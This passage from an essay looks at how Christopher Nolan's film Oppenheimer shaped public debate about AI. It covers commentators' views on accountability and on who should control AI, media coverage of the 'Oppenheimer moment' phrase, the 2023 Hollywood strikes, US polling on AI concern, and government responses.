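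In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, criticises an earlier essay in which Amodei proposed the evaluators as a voluntary commitment. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but points out that everything Amodei suggests would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of it. He writes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He argues that if they earn a fifth of what the person at the next desk earns, they will eventually apply for that person's job. He says bank supervisors can do similar work only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines.

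The November proposals partly address this, since Amodei now wants a legal mandate, but they don't settle who pays the inspectors. "Disingenuous" seems the wrong word for Amodei, and even Karpf doesn't use it. But a sincere company can still write rules that suit itself, so Congress should care less about his motives than about who drafts the law, who pays the inspectors and whether anyone can still sue. By early December, 11 weeks after his first essay, Congress had passed nothing, so the public was still relying on the companies' promises.

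### Scientists, workers and the state

Kai Bird, who co-wrote the biography behind the film, sees parallels between the start of the nuclear age and AI today, according to Physics World's *The biographer who inspired Christopher Nolan’s blockbuster film Oppenheimer*. Weiss reports that at the New York preview panel, Bird said he hoped the film would start a conversation about the need for "scientists as public intellectuals to advise us". The idea is appealing, but advisers can't make anyone listen. Oppenheimer was himself a public intellectual, well known enough to appear on magazine covers, and that didn't save him.

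The physicist's grandson, Charles Oppenheimer, would put more of the blame on the people who didn't listen. McCluskey (2023), in *J. Robert Oppenheimer's Grandson on What the Movie Gets Right*, interviewed him the week after the film opened. Charles said his grandfather was right about how to manage atomic energy, and that the world could have avoided an arms race between 1945 and 1947 if governments had followed his proposals. He blamed the arms race on a scientific misunderstanding, because Truman and others thought they could keep the bomb secret and the Russians would never get one. He didn't apply this to AI in the interview, but he said that humanity now has technologies it could destroy itself with and has to "unite in a new way".

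He may be too confident about the missed chance. Stalin wanted a bomb and might well have refused any plan that opened Soviet territory to an international authority. But he is right that the government overruled its best expert on a point of fact, and that the expert was correct. Nolan's lesson leaves out the share of responsibility that belongs to the officials who did the crushing.

Michael Nielsen, a researcher who has worked on AI and at Los Alamos, spoke to people with less power than Truman or Oppenheimer. He gave a short talk to an audience that included many AI workers before a private screening of the film, and published it as *Prefatory remarks on 'Oppenheimer'* (Nielsen, 2023). He described a senior person at an AI start-up who put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at about 50%. When Nielsen asked why, in that case, they worked there, they answered, "in the meantime I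 get to have a nice house and car".

This person blamed neither the AI nor anyone else. Nolan worried that people would disown their actions, but some apparently admit to them cheerfully and carry on. Nielsen compared workers who fear AI and build it anyway with the participants in the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb. Before judging those participants, he wanted to understand how their moral thinking changed, and he admitted that he was not yet confident which choices to recommend. He did praise a memoir by Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos in 1944 after it became clear that Germany was not building a bomb.

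By leaving, Rotblat limited his own part in building the bomb, but his departure hardly affected the project. AI workers may have more influence if they act together, because their employers can replace one worried engineer much more easily than a thousand. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI down if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026).

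Alex Karp thinks engineers who refuse to build weapons are the ones failing in their duty. Karp runs Palantir, which sells software to armed forces and intelligence agencies, so he has an obvious interest in the question. In *Our Oppenheimer Moment*, a July 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, he criticised Silicon Valley's reluctance to do military work and argued that the United States should press on with AI weapons because its adversaries would not wait while Americans debated the ethics. He is right that refusing has consequences too, and an engineer who refuses should be able to defend them. Karp gives a reason to build the weapons, but someone would still have to answer for how they were used.

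### "They care who dropped it"

Erik Torenberg of the technology investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wants the government to decide. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026) starts from a scene in Nolan's film in which Oppenheimer visits Truman after the bombings and says he feels he has blood on his hands. Truman asks whether anyone in Hiroshima or Nagasaki cares who built the bomb. "They care who dropped it," he says, and he calls Oppenheimer a crybaby as he leaves.

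Torenberg says the meeting happened and was about as hostile as the film shows. Truman did use the word "crybaby", although the firm evidence for this is a later letter, and Oppenheimer did suggest giving Los Alamos back to the Indians. Torenberg gives no source for the line about who dropped the bomb, so it is safer to attribute it to the Truman of Nolan's film.

He then imagines that a private company, "McBombalds", had built the bomb in 1945 with Oppenheimer in charge. Oppenheimer rings Truman to say the test worked and two bombs are ready, and Truman says he will buy both. Oppenheimer replies that the board is uncomfortable with bombing cities, and offers a demonstration somewhere uninhabited, or a bomb with a switch that disarms it near large populations. The company would keep its own bombs without the switch. Torenberg is criticizing Anthropic, which was reluctant in early 2026 to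 give the government the military access it wanted. He grants that the US government won't always be the most responsible owner of such a technology, but concludes that "America is all we have." If AI is as powerful as Amodei believes, he argues, somebody has to control its military use, and critics of the government must explain why a company deserves that power more.

The challenge is fair, and nobody elected Anthropic's board. But a supplier that declines some orders isn't claiming to rule the country, and an official can control a weapon without answering for what it does. Torenberg's story is also unfair to the real Oppenheimer, who did not hold out for a demonstration. In June 1945 he sat on a panel of four scientists that told the government it saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. He had helped decide how to use the bomb as well as how to build it, so he had more to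 feel guilty about than Truman implied.

The scene supports Nolan in one way. Truman says that the man who used the weapon is responsible, and doesn't blame the bomb, the physicists or the inevitable progress of science. Nolan wants the same from anyone who uses AI. But accountability in Nolan's sense also requires consequences. Truman faced no penalty for Hiroshima, and American voters returned him to office three years later.

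Applied to AI, though, the line undercuts Nolan's position because it excuses the builder. He wanted the people who program an AI system to be held responsible for it along with the people who use it, and there is no reason both shouldn't be. Truman's responsibility for the order did not reduce Oppenheimer's responsibility for the bomb and his advice. The case against AI's builders is stronger in one respect, because an AI agent chooses many of its own steps after its user gives the order, whereas a bomb falls where someone drops it. Those choices depend partly on how the agent's makers trained it, so they can't leave all the responsibility for them to the user.

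## What the film changed in public debate about AI

Torenberg could build an argument about AI on one scene from *Oppenheimer* because he expected readers to know the film. The film had given people who already compared AI with the bomb a shared story and a handy phrase. There is much less evidence that it changed what the public thinks about AI or what governments do about it.

### The comparison before the film

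Nolan did not start the comparison. Streshinsky writes that she wanted to interview him partly because "over and over" she was hearing people liken the present to the mid-1940s. The last speaker in the TED session she attended on generative AI had grown up in Los Alamos. He was evidently Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and he argued that the only way to keep world order was to deter others with better AI weapons. Nolan himself had used the bomb as a warning about new technology in his 2020 thriller *Tenet*.

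Some of the people building AI had been comparing their work to the Manhattan Project for years. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told *The New York Times* in 2019 that the project had "the level of ambition we aspire to". The newspaper published the remark in March 2023, and Fox Business' *Tech giant Sam Altman compares powerful AI research to dawn of nuclear warfare* (2023) repeats it. Altman also paraphrased Oppenheimer, saying, "Technology happens because it is possible." This comes close to the abdication of responsibility that Nolan complained about, because it leaves out the people who decide to build the technology.

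When people asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, how he could work on something dangerous, he used to answer with a line from Oppenheimer, that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it. Oppenheimer had added, at his 1954 hearing, that you argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. Metz (2023), in *'The godfather of AI' leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, reports that Hinton no longer gives this answer. Hinton told Metz that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't.

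In May 2023, two months before *Oppenheimer* was released, Tom's Guide's *The Godfather of AI is leaving Google with a stark warning* reported that Hinton seemed keen to avoid becoming "the Oppenheimer of AI". Later that month, at a hearing where Altman was testifying, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb.

### What the headlines kept

News coverage of the New York panel featured both the phrase "Oppenheimer moment", which Nolan attributed to unnamed researchers, and his own argument about accountability. Rolling Stone UK put the phrase in its headline and the argument underneath. CGTN's *Director Chris Nolan warns of AI reaching its 'Oppenheimer moment'* (2023) also included "accountability" in the headline. Euronews' *We have to hold people accountable for what they do* (2023) led with the argument, but its opening paragraph turned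 his remarks into a warning about AI's influence on Hollywood.

Other outlets changed what Nolan meant. According to *Christopher Nolan wants Oppenheimer to be a cautionary tale for Silicon Valley*, he called it terrifying that companies might avoid responsibility for AI as they had for algorithms. GameSpot's headline, *Chris Nolan Talks "Terrifying Possibilities" Of AI*, makes AI itself sound terrifying. In *'Oppenheimer' director Christopher Nolan says AI in film carries 'responsibilities'*, Thayer applied Nolan's general point about inventors to the entertainment industry. Prothom Alo ran AFP's story under a headline calling the film "a warning to world on AI", although Nolan had told the *Bulletin* that he did not make films to send a message.

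AFP explained the "Oppenheimer moment" as a reference to the first atomic tests, when some people feared a chain reaction that would destroy the planet. In the same story, Nolan says AI researchers look to Oppenheimer for guidance on their responsibilities. The story therefore gave readers two meanings of the phrase, and AFP's was closer to the fear of runaway AI than to anything Nolan had stressed.

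These are only a handful of outlets, and most people who read past the headline would have found the remark about accountability. But the phrase "Oppenheimer moment" was much easier to reuse. In September 2023 New York Magazine headlined a profile *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*. Alex Karp had already used the phrase in the headline of his case for building AI weapons. In April 2024 Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, used it to argue for the opposite when he opened a conference in Vienna on international rules for autonomous weapons. By 2026 Torenberg used it to argue that the government should control the military use of AI.

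People who say AI is having an "Oppenheimer moment" agree that something momentous is happening but disagree about nearly everything else. Using the phrase doesn't commit them to doing anything. Nolan's point about accountability is harder to adopt, because anyone who repeats it has to say who should be held responsible for what.

### A recruiting film for physicists

On the weekend the film opened, Altman posted that he had hoped it "would inspire a generation of kids to be physicists", but that it had "really missed the mark". He added that *The Social Network*, the 2010 film about the founding of Facebook, had managed this for start-up founders, and Elon Musk replied, "Indeed."

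NDTV's *Open AI CEO Feels 'Oppenheimer' Failed To Inspire Children To Be Physicists* (2023) collected some of the mockery of Sam Altman's view. One user wrote a mock chatbot prompt asking for a version of *Oppenheimer* that would make viewers want to become physicists while keeping the plot as close to the original as possible. Another said somebody should make a film to inspire children about the pitfalls of AI. The Mary Sue's *The Absolutely Horrific 'Oppenheimer' Takes Are Detracting From Genuine Criticism* asked what Altman had expected to find inspiring about the atomic bomb.

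Altman was not being as silly as his critics thought. 4gravitons' physics blog post *Why You Might Want to Inspire Kids to Be Physicists* (2023) notes that *The Social Network* apparently did inspire people to found companies, even though its founders behave badly. Audiences enjoy imagining that kind of power and ability. If so, a director cannot count on a cautionary tale to put people off, and *Oppenheimer* may have made some teenagers want to work somewhere like Los Alamos. One post is weak evidence about how Silicon Valley received the film. Altman's critics still had a point, because he headed the best-known AI company and had compared his work with the Manhattan Project, yet his public complaint about a film on the project's consequences was that it wouldn't help recruitment.

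### The strikes

Hollywood's writers had been on strike since May 2023, and its actors joined them on 14 July, the day before the panel. Striking actors could not promote their films, so Nolan had to do more of the publicity for *Oppenheimer*. Culture Slate reported that he would not work on another film until the strike ended.

The writers wanted to stop studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts. Pride reported that the actors objected to what they said was a proposal to scan performers, pay them once and then reuse their likenesses without further consent or pay. The studios denied proposing this for background actors. Nolan told the panel that these disputes came down to accountability, which gave his warning a second meaning. Accountability had meant that someone would answer for a disaster, perhaps one involving nuclear weapons, while in Hollywood it meant that a studio should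 ask before using someone's face and pay them for it.

Nolan's argument works better when applied to the 2023 Hollywood strikes. The studios would decide how to use AI, and the unions were negotiating directly with them. Nobody in the strikes thought that a script-writing program had escaped human control. The unions could also enforce their demands by stopping work. Their settlements that autumn limited the use of AI in writing and required consent and payment for many digital copies of actors. Nolan can take little credit for this, since the writers had made their demands before he said anything publicly about AI. The strikes probably helped Nolan more than he helped the strikers, because they gave entertainment reporters a reason to cover his remarks.

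### Public opinion

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American polling organisation, has asked a similar question since 2021: whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) gives the full series, in percentages of US adults:

| Dates of survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
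|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

(The 2021 version spoke of "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave examples of what they do.)

The 14-point rise in concern, which Pew's Alec Tyson told TechNewsWorld was "a notable shift", could all have happened by June, before the film opened. Pew's interviews began ten days after the opening, but it had last asked the question in December 2022, about two weeks after the release of ChatGPT. In between came GPT-4, an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems, Hinton's resignation, a statement by leading researchers that AI might cause human extinction, and the strikes.

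Other polls suggest that much of the concern about AI predated the film. In May, Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reported that most Americans already thought AI could threaten civilisation. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), based on a survey of 11,201 adults, notes that concern rose as more people heard about AI. The share who had heard a lot rose seven points, to 33%. Concern also rose in every age group, by 13 points among adults under 30 and 16 among those 65 and over, so if the film caused the increase, it affected the oldest group at least as much as the youngest.

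Polls about AI ending the human race offer a better test, because the question is closer to the film's subject and the polls are nearer to its release. In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you* (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about this possibility, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov put the question to 1,989 adults that November, after the release of *Oppenheimer*, the figure was 43%. By the end of 2024 it had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov (2025) then found that it rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, long after the film had left cinemas. The film may have kept the first fall from being larger, but these figures show no sign that it raised concern.

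Answers to this question are also not very firm. In a second poll in April 2023, YouGov found that 46% of people were concerned about AI ending the human race, but only 43% were concerned about the human race ending at all. Naming a cause apparently makes people more worried. In the same poll, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending the human race, so more people already worried about nuclear weapons than about AI before Nolan's film came out.

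None of these polls compares people who saw the film with people who didn't. Researchers in Italy made that comparison for attitudes to nuclear weapons, using representative surveys from before and after the film's release. Younger people, men and the better educated were more likely to have seen it, so the researchers adjusted for those differences. They found some evidence that the film increased support for negotiated arms control, but not with every method they used. The film did not change viewers' attitudes to giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, the spread of the weapons or their use.

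If Oppenheimer, a three-hour film about the atomic bomb, barely changed what people thought about atomic bombs, it probably didn't change what they thought about AI, which it never mentions. Opinions about AI may have been less settled in 2023 and so easier to shift, but this would need evidence.

Concern has risen more recently among the young. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 55% of adults under 30 are now more concerned than excited, up from 42% in 2023, while the overall figure has hardly changed. Jobs are a more likely cause than an old film, since 73% of them expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. These figures suggest that Nolan was right about the direction of opinion when he told Travers that people were completely rejecting AI, though "completely" was too strong because most young adults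 also use chatbots.

YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 adult citizens in the spring, and the results give some reason to doubt that people see AI as godlike. Only 10% thought it was better than professionals at making complex ethical decisions, and 58% thought it was worse. Three-quarters wanted more regulation, but people can want regulation without voting for it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues.

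### Governments and campaigners

Campaigners against nuclear weapons hoped *Oppenheimer* would affect people as *The Day After* had. President Reagan wrote in his diary that the 1983 television film, which showed a nuclear attack on Kansas, left him greatly depressed. NTI, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, called Nolan's film "another opportunity to raise awareness and effect change". A writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) sounded less hopeful. He contrasted the effect of *The Day After* with a podcast on *Oppenheimer* in which four *New York Times* journalists discussed the man, the politics of the 1940s and the dangers of AI. By that account, interest in AI may have taken attention from the film's subject.

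American politicians were already working on AI policy before the film opened. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, set out a plan for AI legislation in June 2023. On 21 July, the day the film opened, the White House announced safety promises from seven AI companies.

The Federation of American Scientists gave Nolan its Public Service Award on 15 November 2023 for depicting Oppenheimer and for bringing the threat of nuclear weapons "back into public discussion" (Federation of American Scientists, 2023). It was the federation's first award for a contribution through cinema. Its citation for Nolan did not mention AI. The honouree it recognised for work on AI was Alondra Nelson, who had worked on AI governance at the White House.

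Schumer left for a late vote, but Senator Todd Young stayed for a discussion of emerging global threats. Nolan and Young sparred over AI regulation, though neither Andersen nor the federation reports what they said. Young was already one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI, so he was in a position to influence regulation. Nothing suggests that Nolan changed his mind.

The film made the Oppenheimer name more useful to campaigners, and they used it more. In February 2024 the Elders, a group of former world leaders, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling for "long-view leadership" on climate change, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI. Charles Oppenheimer signed it, and CNBC put "Oppenheimer's grandson" in its headline, a few weeks before the Academy Awards. Its signatories wanted governments to act together,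 which is closer to what his grandfather wanted in 1946 than to Nolan's demand that companies answer for their products. Austria had also been campaigning for rules on autonomous weapons for years before the film gave its foreign minister, Schallenberg, a better way to make the case in his Vienna speech.

There is better evidence that a president paid attention to another film from that July. The Associated Press reported on 30 October 2023 that Joe Biden had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. Its villain is a rogue AI called the Entity, which sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and said that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he would have found plenty to worry about in the film. Biden signed an executive order on AI the day the story appeared.

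Reed told the story as an amusing anecdote, and officials had already been working on the order for months, so the film may have made no difference. But the story fits poorly with Nolan's warning about the separate-entity claim, because Biden watched a film that portrayed AI as an entirely separate entity and then signed an order requiring the developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
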